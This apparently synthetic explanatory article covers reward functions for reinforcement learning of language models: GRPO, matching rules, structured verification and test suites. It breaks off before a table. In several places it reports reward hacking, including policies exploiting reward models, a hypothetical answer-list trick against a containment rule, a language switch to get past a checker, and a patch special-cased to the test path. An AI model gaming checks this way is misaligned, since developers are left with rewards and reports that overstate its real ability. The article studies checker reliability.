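# Language-model judges and deterministic verifiers as reward functions in reinforcement learning

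## How does a reward function steer reinforcement learning, and which kinds are compared?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its attempts at a task and changing the system so that higher-scoring attempts become more likely. Each score is a number called the reward, and the procedure that computes it is the reward function. Developers apply reinforcement learning to language models that have already learned to write by predicting text, to improve abilities such as solving mathematics problems, writing programs or answering medical questions.

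The language model being trained is called the policy. A rollout is one complete answer from the policy, or one complete sequence of actions when the task involves using software tools. A checker assigns each rollout a reward. The checker may be a line of code that compares two strings, a program that runs tests, or a second language model with grading instructions. All three make mistakes, and the policy learns from incorrect rewards as well as correct ones.

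### From a reward to an update

A training step starts with a prompt, such as a physics question. The policy answers it several times, and the answers differ because a language model picks each word partly at random. The checker gives each answer a reward, often 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a large run of this kind by the Chinese company DeepSeek, with 32 questions per step and 16 answers to each, for 10,400 steps. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. During the run, the model received no worked solutions, only rewards for correct final answers and for following a set format.

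The algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate what reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and takes the average reward of the answers to the same prompt as its yardstick. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

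$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $s$ is the standard deviation of its rewards, a measure of how widely they spread. A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Every token (word or word fragment) in the rollout receives the same advantage, so a sound line of reasoning goes down as a whole if the checker rejects its last line. The full method also limits how far one update can move the policy, and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. Neither of those terms depends on whether an answer is right.

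GRPO therefore gets information about correctness only from the rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves, in an idealised setting, that GRPO raises the policy's probability of success, defined as a reward of 1, above that of the reference copy. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, points out that the proof holds for any right-or-wrong reward, so the method amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including wrong answers.

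### Eight answers to one question

Suppose a question asks for a length and the reference answer is "0.5 m". The policy writes eight answers, of which three are correct ("0.5 m", "50 cm" and "1/2 metre") and five are wrong ("0.5 mm", "5 m", "0.25 m", "1 m" and "2 m").

A perfect checker gives three rewards of 1 and five of 0, so the mean is 3/8 = 0.375. When rewards are all 0 or 1 and the checker accepts $k$ of $G$ answers, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, here $\sqrt{15}/8 \approx 0.484$. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 = +1.29, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484 = −0.77. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) writes the two advantages in terms of the accepted share $\hat{p}$, as $\sqrt{(1-\hat{p})/\hat{p}}$ for accepted answers and $-\sqrt{\hat{p}/(1-\hat{p})}$ for rejected ones. The update therefore pushes each accepted answer up more strongly when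 fewer answers are accepted.

If exact string match replaces the perfect checker, only one of the eight answers, "0.5 m", passes. It gets an advantage of +2.65, and the other seven get −0.38. "50 cm" and "1/2 metre" are also correct, but the update penalises them as much as the incorrect "2 m". A language-model judge might instead accept all three correct answers but misread a unit and accept "0.5 mm" as well. Half the group would then pass, with advantages of +1 for the accepted answers and −1 for the rest.

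| Answer | Correct? | Perfect checker | Exact match | Judge with one error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "0.5 m" | yes | +1.29 | +2.65 | +1 |
| "50 cm", "1/2 metre" | yes | +1.29 | −0.38 | +1 |
| "0.5 mm" | no | −0.77 | −0.38 | +1 |
| "5 m", "0.25 m", "1 m", "2 m" | no | −0.77 | −0.38 | −1 |

Both faulty checkers still favour correct answers on average. Under exact match, the three correct answers average +0.63 and the five wrong ones −0.38, a gap of 1.01. The gap is 1.60 for the judge and 2.07 for the perfect checker. Exact match rewards the answer key's way of writing lengths as well as correct physics, and little is lost if the policy learns to write them that way. The judge's error, however, rewards a wrong answer as strongly as a right one.

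The size of the update does not indicate whether the checker made a mistake. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that for 0/1 rewards the GRPO update on a prompt equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards times a contrast between accepted and rejected answers. The standard deviation is 0.48 for the perfect checker and 0.33 for exact match. It is largest, at 0.50, for the judge, even though the judge approved a wrong answer.

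When all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. If the three correct answers had been "50 cm", "1/2 metre" and "500 mm", exact match would have given all eight answers a reward of zero. If the checker accepts each answer independently with probability $p$, all $G$ rewards in a group are equal with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For eight answers, that is about 2% at an acceptance rate of three in eight, and 34% at one in eight, the rate for exact match in the example above. Such groups are common even without checker errors. Bay and Yearick calculated from the recorded solve rates of 215,608 mathematics problems that 44% of groups of eight would have equal rewards. A checker that rejects correct answers on hard problems increases the number of these groups.

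Two popular variants of GRPO treat the standard deviation differently. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by it, so the advantages under exact match in the example would be +0.875 and −0.125. DAPO discards groups whose rewards are all equal, which have a standard deviation of zero, and samples more. Neither variant corrects a wrong verdict, because the signs of the advantages stay the same.

### Matching rules, structured verification and judges

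Language-model judges and deterministic verifiers replaced an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that method, people compare pairs of answers, a separate network called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and its score serves as the reward. Because human comparisons are expensive, researchers first replaced the people. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), a language model compared answers for harmlessness by answering multiple-choice questions, while people still compared answers for helpfulness. Researchers then trained a reward model on these comparisons, as before.

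Researchers then removed the reward model too. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 a description or a few examples of the behaviour they wanted, and used its verdicts directly as rewards for other learning agents. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, did the same to train language models. Their grader rated each answer from 1 to 10, and the reward was the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the grader gave to each and rescaled to run from −1 to 1. They did this partly because a reward model becomes outdated as training proceeds and the policy's answers grow unlike the early ones the reward model learned from.

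A judge is a language model that scores rollouts from instructions alone, without being trained for the task. A trained verifier is a model fine-tuned only to decide whether an answer is correct. A judge replies in prose, which code then converts into a number. In NVIDIA's tutorial for NeMo Gym, software for building training environments, the judge decides whether the policy helped with a harmless request or wrongly refused it. The program inserts the request and the response into a prompt template, sends it to the judge and searches the reply for one of two labels. "Complied" gives a reward of 1, "refused" gives 0, and a reply with neither label gives 0.5. Some of a judge's errors can therefore come from the code that parses its replies.

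A judge may work from the prompt alone, or it may also see a reference answer, which reduces its job to deciding whether two answers agree. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, used judges this way, taking as the reward either a plain 0 or 1 or the probability behind that verdict. For open-ended tasks the judge can instead receive a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that it marks as met or not met. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific prompt. In one version of their method the reward is

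$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. They gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. An answer that meets one essential and one optional criterion but misses one important one therefore scores 1.3/2.0 = 0.65. Checking an answer against a key is the special case of a rubric with one criterion.

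Rule-based rewards developed separately. *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training open language models, gave the approach its usual name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), though it acknowledged earlier work that had rewarded correct mathematics similarly. It replaced the reward model with a fixed function that returned 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. About 15,000 of its prompts were mathematics problems, and code extracted each final answer and compared it with the key. Another 15,000 were instructions with a constraint, and a small program for each type of constraint tested whether the answer obeyed it.

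There are two kinds of deterministic checker. A matching rule extracts a final answer and compares it with a reference, as exact text, as a number or as an algebraic expression. Structured verification parses or executes the output and tests its parts, such as the fields of a form, the results of a program on test cases, or the state of a database after a model has acted on it. OpenAI's *Graders*, the documentation for a fine-tuning service that the company is phasing out, gives a simple example of structured verification in which the policy must output a name and an email address. Code scores the two fields separately, requiring the email to be exact but tolerating small misspellings in the name, and averages the results. The policy can then earn partial credit, which a single comparison of the whole output would not give. The service also offered plain string checks and model graders, so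 a developer could use any of the three or combine them.

*DeepSeek-R1* brought rule-based rewards into wide use. Its mathematics problems required the final answer in a set place, such as a box, so that code could find it, and its programming problems came with test cases. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies learn to exploit them during long runs. It used them for general requests, which have no answer key, but for the same reason it limited preference-based rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage.

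Rules cannot check every answer. In exam data that Su and colleagues examined, only 60.3% of mathematics problems had a single-term numerical answer that rules can verify, and only 45.4% of questions across many subjects did. Rubrics and judges can score the rest, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes these as strongly dependent on the quality of the verifier. Many developers now combine rules and judges. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) checks a rubric criterion with code if code can extract what the criterion asks about, and with a judge otherwise. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains a model to predict how software environments respond to an agent, combines rubric scores from a judge with verdicts from code at a ratio of nine to one. The small share of code helps keep the model from exploiting the judge.

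### Accuracy, consistency and resistance to exploitation

A checker produces a false positive when it accepts a wrong answer and a false negative when it rejects a correct one. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers accepted, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct answers rejected. In the example, exact match accepts none of the five wrong answers and rejects two of the three correct ones, so its false-positive rate is 0% and its false-negative rate is 67%. The judge's rates are 20% and 0%, respectively.

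Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that match the intended one. Here it is 75% for exact match (six of eight) and 88% for the judge (seven of eight). Accuracy is convenient, but it depends on the mix of answers. Exact match would be 100% accurate on eight wrong answers if none resembled "0.5 m". The two error rates measure each kind of mistake separately. Subtracting both from 1 gives the Youden index J, which is 0.33 for exact match here and 0.80 for the judge.

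All of these measures presuppose an intended verdict, which somebody has to decide. Gupta and Joshi give the example of a correct final answer reached through faulty steps. Accepting it is right if the developer wants correct answers, but if the developer wants valid reasoning, it is a false positive that every rule that checks only the final answer will produce.

Consistency, which is separate from accuracy, is a checker's tendency to return the same verdict when it scores the same rollout again. Measuring it takes repeated runs but no human labels, which makes it easy to report and easy to mistake for accuracy. For example, a judge that accepts the incorrect answer "0.5 mm" in ten out of ten runs is perfectly consistent but less accurate than an inconsistent judge that accepts it in seven.

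Ordinary checking code is deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. Judges usually generate text with some randomness. NVIDIA's example sets the judge's sampling temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero, but its tutorial still lists non-determinism as a drawback of using a judge. A deterministic check can still be inaccurate. The rule-based baseline of Su and colleagues tests whether the reference answer appears anywhere in the policy's answer. In the example, every run of such a rule would wrongly accept "0.5 mm", which contains the characters "0.5 m", and wrongly reject "50 cm".

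Accuracy and consistency also don't determine how easily a policy can exploit the checker. The same containment rule might be quite accurate on the answers a policy writes at the start of training, but a policy that learned to end every answer with a list running from "0.1 m" to "0.9 m" would collect the reward on many questions without solving them. These false positives are exploitable because they depend on something the policy can learn to produce. A checker that reverses one verdict in ten at random is neither fully accurate nor consistent, but the policy can't learn to exploit its mistakes because no phrase or format triggers them.

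## How accurate are exact-match and answer-matching rules?

Matching rules rarely accept a wrong answer, but they often reject a correct one that differs in form from the answer key. Measured rejection rates for correct answers range from about 5% to 70%, depending on the rule's settings and the kind of answer. If a rule rejects a correct answer once, it will reject that answer every time the policy writes it.

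### From a rollout to a verdict

The documentation for *Math Verify*, a widely used Hugging Face library, divides answer checking into three steps: extract the answer, convert it to a common form and compare it with the reference.

A rule must first extract the answer, because a rollout may contain pages of reasoning. The library searches the text with a series of patterns, from the most specific answer format to the most general, and if a pattern matches in several places, it tries the last match first. PyTorch's reward parser for competition mathematics is stricter and takes the answer from between two tags. If the policy leaves out the tags and ends with "The length is 0.5 m", such a rule finds nothing to compare and gives no reward, even if the answer matches the key exactly. Gupta and Joshi report that the choice of extraction method alone can shift scores on MATH, a standard set of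 competition problems, by up to 10 points.

Normalisation then removes differences that should not matter. The copy of the library's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists spacing, typesetting commands, boxes around answers and units among the things this step handles. If a rule deletes units, the three correct answers in the running example, "0.5 m", "50 cm" and "1/2 metre", become 0.5, 50 and 1/2. Later comparisons then cannot match "50 cm" to the key, because nothing shows that the 50 was in centimetres. The incorrect "0.5 mm" also becomes 0.5, which matches the key.

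The last step compares what remains of the two answers. A string comparison rejects "1/2" when the reference answer is "0.5", because the text differs. A numeric comparison evaluates both answers and accepts them if they differ by less than a set tolerance. The default settings in HKUST-NLP's *(Math) Evalution* allow a relative difference of one part in a billion, or one in a thousand for percentages. A symbolic comparison uses computer algebra to recognise, for instance, that $a+b$ equals $b+a$. The numeric and symbolic comparisons both accept "1/2".

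A rule that keeps the units still rejects "50 cm" unless it can also convert them. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) gives the similar example of "3 hours" and "180 minutes", which rules tend to treat as different answers. The table shows how four possible rules would grade the "50 cm" example, assuming that extraction succeeds.

| Answer | Correct? | Exact string | Delete units, compare strings | Delete units, compare values | Convert units, compare values |
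|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "0.5 m" | yes | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| "1/2 metre" | yes | reject | reject | accept | accept |
| "50 cm" | yes | reject | reject | reject | accept |
| "0.5 mm" | no | reject | accept | accept | reject |
| "5 m", "0.25 m", "1 m", "2 m" | no | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| Youden index J | | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.47 | 1.00 |

Deleting units before comparing strings makes the comparison worse, because it adds a false positive and doesn't recover any of the correct answers that were rejected. Comparing values improves on both string rules, but it would give the incorrect answer "0.5 mm" the same advantage of +1.29 as the two correct answers that pass.

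The rule a training run uses can depend on which software is installed. PyTorch's parser compares answers symbolically if Math-Verify is installed, and otherwise strips spaces and compares the strings. The same training script could therefore reward "1/2" on one machine and reject it on another.

### How many correct answers do rules reject?

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 226,000 answers that Prime Verifier, a common rule-based checker, had rejected. A model with 7 billion parameters had written them for problems in Big-Math, a collection of more than 250,000 problems with answer keys. Every answer was boxed as required, so none was rejected for a missing box. Two other language models then compared each answer with the key. Xu and colleagues counted an answer as correct if both models accepted it, which they did for 87,000 answers (38.5%). The models' prompt contained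 only examples of answers to accept, which might have made them lenient, but a hand check of 200 accepted answers found only one mistake.

The 38.5% is the share of rejected answers that were correct, whereas the false-negative rate is the share of correct answers that were rejected. If Prime Verifier had also accepted 700,000 answers, all of them correct, its 87,000 wrong rejections would amount to a false-negative rate of 11%. Huang and colleagues measured the false-negative rate of other rules directly and found an average of 14%.

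Differences in wording caused most of the mistaken rejections in the Big-Math audit, followed by differences in formatting and notation. In one case, the answer key was "A stopped clock shows the correct time more often", and the rule rejected "stopped". In another, the key was the interval $(-\infty, -5)$ and the model wrote $k < -5$. Some cases depend on how strict the developer wants to be. Xu and colleagues treat 1.3% as equivalent to a key of 1.27%, but a stricter examiner might not.

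Physics answers are harder for rules to match. *StudyBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate matching rule for each of nine answer types, such as numbers, equations, intervals and short phrases. The rules accepted 739 of the 6,720 answers that the model Qwen3-8B gave to olympiad questions. A language-model judge then checked the 5,981 rejected answers and accepted 1,753 of them. Counting all accepted answers as correct, the rules had a recall (the share of correct answers they accepted) of 739/2,492 = 29.65%.

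Chen and colleagues also give the rules a precision of 1, meaning that every accepted answer is correct, but they assumed this and did not use the judge to check the 739 answers that the rules had accepted. The recall also depends on the judge, because they treat its verdicts as correct. If half of its 1,753 acceptances were mistaken, recall would be about 46%, which is still low. The rules and the judge agreed almost perfectly on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. They disagreed mainly on equations, intervals, numerical values, answers with several parts and short phrases.

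The same rule can look better or worse depending on which figure a paper reports. A recall of 30% looks far worse than anything in the mathematics audits, but the judge overturned 29% of rejections, compared with 38.5% in Big-Math. Qwen3-8B solved few of these problems in a form that the rules could match, so the mistaken rejections outnumber the accepted answers.

Part of the variation comes from checker settings. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways guaranteed to preserve their meaning, such as adding a space or writing a fraction as a decimal. Any rejection is therefore an error, and no human or model has to label it. Xin tested four configurations of common mathematics checkers and scored each only on the forms it is supposed to handle.

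| Configuration | Accepted | Rejected | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser from the DeepSeekMath line | 95.2% | 4.8% | 0% |
| Exact string, then numeric, then symbolic comparison | 87.3% | 0% | 12.7% |
| Math-Verify, default typesetting mode | 79.9% | 20.1% | 0% |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression mode | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |

The two modes of Math-Verify disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. In the default mode, 93% of the errors involved spacing or punctuation. For example, it accepted a typeset one-half but rejected it when a full stop or a line break followed. The second configuration in the table returned no wrong verdicts on these rewrites but failed to return any verdict on one in eight. A training script that assigns a reward of 0 after a crash would still penalise those answers.

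The string normaliser leads partly because of how it was scored. Its 95.2% excludes 2,062 unreduced fractions, which it is not designed to handle and all of which it rejected. Xin had also made up 2,000 of the reference answers to cover rare forms. On the other reference answers, acceptance ranged from 57.5% to 88.3%, and the normaliser fell slightly behind the three-step configuration. These percentages don't predict the false-negative rate in training, because a policy does not produce the rewrites in equal numbers. They do show that "checked with Math-Verify" is too vague a description to reproduce a reward from.

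### What rejected answers cost in training

If a policy gets the length question in each of 12 passes through the training data and generates eight answers each time, an exact-match rule will reject "1/2 metre" every time it appears in those 96 answers. A checker that rejected correct answers at random, with the same overall false-negative rate of two in three, would accept "1/2 metre" about a third of the time, giving the policy some evidence that the answer is correct.

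This repetition also matters within a group of answers to the same question. If a checker rejected each correct answer independently with probability 20%, it would reject all three correct answers in a group only 0.8% of the time. If it always rejected either all three or none, it would reject all three 20% of the time. Real rules fall between these extremes. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a rule's failures on eight answers to the same question, although shared difficulty may explain part of it.

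Early in training runs by Xu and colleagues, the rule-based Prime Verifier marked every answer wrong for about 50% of questions, so GRPO could learn nothing from them. When language models re-marked the same answers, the figure was 35%. Prime Verifier was therefore discarding about 15% of all questions even though the policy had solved them at least once. These tend to be the hard questions, where a rare correct answer is most informative.

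To measure how false negatives affect training, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B twice on questions that had produced them. One run used Prime Verifier alone, and the other added a small trained verifier that re-examined each rejected answer and could restore the reward. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 51.82% with Prime Verifier alone and 54.46% with the added verifier.

| Benchmark | With repair | Prime Verifier alone | Difference |
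|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 68.68% | 58.64% | +10.04 |
| MATH | 73.40% | 72.40% | +1.00 |
| AMC | 43.37% | 44.58% | −1.21 |
| Olympiad | 32.40% | 31.65% | +0.75 |

Nearly all of the gain comes from HardVerify-Math, which Xu and colleagues built from 250 questions whose correct answers Prime Verifier tends to reject. The average difference on the other three benchmarks is 0.2 points. That figure may understate the benefit, because Prime Verifier also graded those benchmarks, and the run without the repair, unlike the run with it, had rewarded only answers in forms that Prime Verifier accepts. A second model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained a similar 2.80 points on average. These results suggest that false negatives reduce accuracy mainly on the kinds of question where they occur, and Xu and colleagues had selected the training questions in this experiment because they produced false negatives.

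Policies can also adapt to a rule. Gupta and Joshi describe models that learned to append a box so that Math-Verify would find the answer, and others that switched to Chinese because the checker rejected answers in English. Both habits recover reward that the rule had withheld, though only the first is harmless. This may help explain why rules with many false negatives can still train a model. Chen and colleagues used only their rules as the training reward, so that the policy had no judge to exploit. GRPO on textbook exercises still raised the share of held-out textbook questions that Qwen3-8B solved within eight attempts from 29% to 39%.

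### Exact match against token overlap

Exact match can also slow training when all its verdicts are right. If a policy seldom produces a fully correct answer, nearly every reward is 0, and a near miss counts the same as nonsense. Such a reward is called sparse. Token overlap, or token F1, gives partial credit instead. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer):

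$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If the reference is "Ludwig van Beethoven", the answer "Beethoven" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/3, so its F1 score is 0.5. "Johann Sebastian Bach" scores 0. Exact match gives both answers 0.

Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, compared three rewards for training a 0.8-billion-parameter model with GRPO to answer questions by searching Wikipedia: exact match, token overlap, and token overlap with a minimum reward of 0.1 for any well-formed answer. They ran each reward with three random seeds and kept everything else the same. They then scored the trained models by exact match on seven question-answering benchmarks.

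Before training, the model answered 9.2% of questions correctly. Over the first 180 steps, the best checkpoints averaged 27.1% with the exact-match reward, 30.5% with token overlap and 30.7% with the minimum added. Exact match came last for all three seeds, even though the test was also scored by exact match. If the choice of reward made no difference, a reward named in advance would have a 1/27 chance, or about 4%, of coming last for all three seeds. The chance that any one of the three rewards would do so is 1/9, so the evidence is suggestive rather than strong.

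Jayadas and colleagues suggest that sparse rewards are the cause. Early in training, just under 5% of the policy's answers matched exactly, and GRPO compared five answers at a time. If each answer independently had a 4.7% chance of matching, all five would fail in 79% of groups, and those groups would contribute nothing to the update. At the match rate of about 21% that the runs reached later, all five would still fail in 31% of groups. Partial credit gives many of these failed answers different scores, so their groups can contribute to the update.

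The experiment doesn't establish this explanation. Jayadas and colleagues did not record how much rewards varied within each group, which would have tested it directly. Exact match did produce the smallest updates for every seed, as the explanation predicts, but other differences between the rewards could have the same effect. Exact match may also simply start slowly. In the longest run it reached 31.8%, ahead of token overlap with the minimum reward (30.9%) but behind plain token overlap (35.2%). Larger groups might fix the problem without partial credit. With 16 answers instead of five, the 79% in the calculation above would fall to 46%.

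On questions that require several linked facts, the exact-match models left 22.8% of their attempts unfinished, compared with 12.7% for token overlap and 5.0% for the minimum reward. Among finished attempts that used two searches, the exact-match models were the most accurate. Their main weakness on these questions was failing to give any answer, and it is unclear whether this would hold for a larger model. Jayadas and colleagues cite two earlier experiments with conflicting results. Token overlap also did better in one, at 7 billion parameters, but did worse in the other, at 3 billion and above, because the policy stopped answering.

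Token overlap is a poor substitute where small differences in text change the meaning. In the length example, "0.5 mm", "5 m" and "2 m" each share one of two words with "0.5 m" and score 0.5, while the correct "50 cm" and "1/2 metre" share none and score 0. These two correct answers would each receive an advantage of −1.46, while each of the five wrong answers would receive +0.21. Partial credit for shared words suits names and short phrases, but it does not fix a rule that cannot interpret units.

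### Wrong answers that rules accept, and wrong keys

False positives are less common than false negatives in matching rules, but they are just as repeatable. In Xin's audit, the three-step configuration accepted numbers within a relative difference of $10^{-4}$ of the reference. An answer that is off by one has a relative difference of $1/b$ from a reference $b$, which falls within the tolerance once $b$ reaches 10,000. The configuration therefore accepted every off-by-one answer when the reference was at least 10,000 and rejected the rest, for an average acceptance rate of 16%. The other three configurations rejected every off-by-one answer.

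Tightening the tolerance brings back false negatives. One question in the benchmark by Xu and colleagues has 6.46 as its key, but the exact answer is 84/13, or about 6.4615. The difference is about 2.4 parts in 10,000, so the exact answer would fail even under the tolerance in Xin's test. A tolerance wide enough to accept it would also accept answers that are off by one when the key is about 4,200 or more. A developer can avoid this trade-off by comparing whole numbers exactly and allowing a margin only for decimals. Because the error is deterministic, one failing test case is enough to find it and confirm the correction.

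A wrong reference answer is harder to catch, because the rule can work as intended and still reward a wrong answer. If the reference answer to the length question were mistakenly "5 m", exact match would give that answer an advantage of +2.65 and penalise all three correct answers. The false-positive rate would be 20% and the false-negative rate 100%, giving a J of −0.20, which is worse than a checker that ignores the answer.

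Gupta and Joshi describe evidence that faulty answer keys are not rare. Zhu and Kang (2026) collected answers that a checker had marked wrong, to use as deliberately false labels, and found that 16.4% were correct. The checker had rejected some because its comparison failed and others because the key was incomplete. In a sample of tasks that ask a model to turn a question into a database query, 62% had annotation errors. Running the rule again would reproduce all of these verdicts, and a better comparison step cannot help when the reference is wrong. Of the remedies Gupta and Joshi reviewed, only re-checking the labels worked.

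## What does structured verification check, and where does it fail?

Structured verification tests what an output contains or does, so it can accept correct outputs that look nothing like the reference and reject wrong ones that look very similar. It typically fails when the code tests a proxy for what the developer wants. For example, a developer may want a working program, but the code only tests it on three sample inputs, so a program that fails on other inputs can still pass.

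### Partial credit for extracted data

Suppose a policy must copy an invoice into JSON, a text format for labelled data. The reference record has a supplier, a date, a total of 120 and a list of three items: desk, lamp and chair. The policy leaves out the chair but gets everything else right. An exact-match check on the whole record gives this output 0, and would also give 0 to a perfect record with its fields in a different order.

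Godoy (2025), in *Extract-0*, used a reward that averages a similarity score over the fields:

$$R = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f \in F} \mathrm{sim}(y_f, y_f^*)$$

Here $F$ is the set of expected fields, $y_f$ is the policy's entry for field $f$ and $y_f^*$ is the reference entry. The code compares numbers by relative difference and dates by how far apart they are. It compares other text by turning each phrase into a vector with a small language model and measuring how closely the vectors align. For lists, it pairs up similar items, ignores pairs with a similarity of 0.35 or less, and divides twice the total similarity of the remaining pairs by the combined length of the two lists. The invoice's item list scores 2 × 2/(2 + 3) = 0.8, so the whole record scores (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.8)/4 = 0.95.

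A record that is not valid JSON or lacks a required field gets 0, however good the rest of it is. *Stockmark-Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni-JapanDocReader* (2026) describes a model for reading Japanese documents. Its reward likewise requires a complete, readable output before it gives partial credit for structure, content and position on the page. Checks on structure also catch errors that barely affect the text. The *OvisOCR2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the examples of a table whose text is mostly correct but whose cells are in the wrong arrangement, and a formula that looks right as a string but fails to render.

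In Godoy's experiment, GRPO raised the average reward on 1,000 held-out tasks from 0.507 to 0.573, and the share of valid JSON from 79.9% to 89.0%. If invalid outputs scored 0, the average among valid outputs rose only from 0.635 to 0.644, so most of the improvement came from producing valid JSON more often. Godoy did not train a comparison model with an exact-match reward, so the experiment doesn't show whether partial credit helped.

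The average only approximates how useful the record is. If the policy copies every other field correctly but writes a total of 1,200 instead of 120, the record still earns at least 0.75, even though nobody could safely use it to pay the bill. A developer can give the total more weight or withhold all reward when it is wrong, but has to anticipate which errors matter.

### Running programs against tests

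Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. Matching the program's text against a reference solution would reject most correct answers, because two correct programs may have few lines in common. If the task is to return the largest number in a list, a test might require that the list 1, 4, 9 gives 9. Any correct program passes, but so does one that always returns the last number. A second test with the list 9, 4, 1 would catch the mistake.

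Short test suites miss many such mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that using 80 times as many tests for HumanEval, a set of Python problems, lowered measured pass rates by up to 28.9%. Like a matching rule, a test suite makes the same grading mistake every time.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested how this affects training, and preregistered the design and main analysis. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 short Python exercises from the MBPP collection. In one arm, the reward came from the original tests, about three per exercise. In the other, about 105 automatically generated tests per exercise replaced them. Each arm had five runs of 400 steps, with the same exercises, random seeds and settings. Zhang then scored both arms on 292 held-out problems, using the larger type of test suite.

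The original tests rewarded about 58.8% of training rollouts and the extra tests 50.4%, a difference of 8.37 points. On the held-out problems, however, the arm trained with the extra tests scored only 0.20 points higher (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74), so the inflated training reward corresponded to almost no measured difference in ability.

The inflation came from 2,821 rollouts that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. They made up 8.8% of all rollouts in that arm and about 15% of the rewarded ones. Zhang audited all 2,821 and found genuine errors in 47.57% (95% interval 36.4% to 60.5%), so about 4% of all rollouts in the arm earned a reward for a program with a genuine error. The others included cases where an extra test rejected correct code or used an input that the exercise did not allow. When Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models, the shares of genuine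 errors were 45% and 63%.

Zhang argues that the effect on ability was small because the tests rewarded mistakes the model already made and did not teach it new ones. The share of rewarded rollouts that failed the extra tests barely rose, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. Untrained models also produced most of the same characteristic wrong outputs. When a group contains both a correct program and a wrong one that passes, GRPO gives them the same advantage, so the reward does not favour the wrong one. But in 11.9% of the groups with any accepted program, all the accepted programs failed the extra tests and received all the positive advantage.

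The result doesn't show that weak tests are harmless. Before the experiment, Zhang set 1.5 points as the largest acceptable loss, and the upper bound on the loss was 0.75. But training improved each arm by only about 2 points, so a loss of 0.75 would be more than a third of the benefit. The models were also small and the programs short. Runs of 800 steps with the two other models showed no increase in the share of groups in which only false positives earned a reward, although a rise of four points could easily have gone undetected for one of them.

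The weak test suites were easy to find before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On the exercises flagged this way, 45.9% of rewarded rollouts during training failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest. Repairing the 18 worst suites would remove about half of these rollouts.

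Tests for larger software have similar gaps. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined 873 patches (code changes) that had passed their tests and entered a coding model's training data. Each differed in text from the reference fix. A language model reviewed the patches that also behaved differently from the reference fix on an input described in the bug report, and judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong. One of these contained a special case for the exact path that the test used.

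### Tests written by language models

Tests that a language model writes to remedy this are often wrong. Rajan had a model write tests to block known wrong patches, then ran each test on the reference fix, which should pass. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, the reference fix failed 65 (61.9%). Rajan examined six of these failures and found a concrete bug behind each, such as an import from the wrong place or a requirement that reversed the function's documented behaviour. Used as a reward, such a test would penalise correct code.

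Running every new test on the reference fix takes little compute and removes these failures, but it doesn't show that the tests catch wrong patches. Of the tests that passed this filter and that a language-model judge approved, Rajan could also run 42 on the wrong patch. The wrong patch passed 16 of them.

Checking a test against one reference fix also gives little evidence of whether it accepts other correct fixes. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPatchTest*, collected 82,579 patches for 619 software issues, about 45 correct and 89 incorrect per issue according to the official tests. They had coding agents write tests for each issue and ran those tests on all the patches. The table shows three of the 12 agents, with the Youden index J calculated from the two average rates. The last column gives the share of issues for which the tests reproduced the original bug and classified every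 patch correctly.

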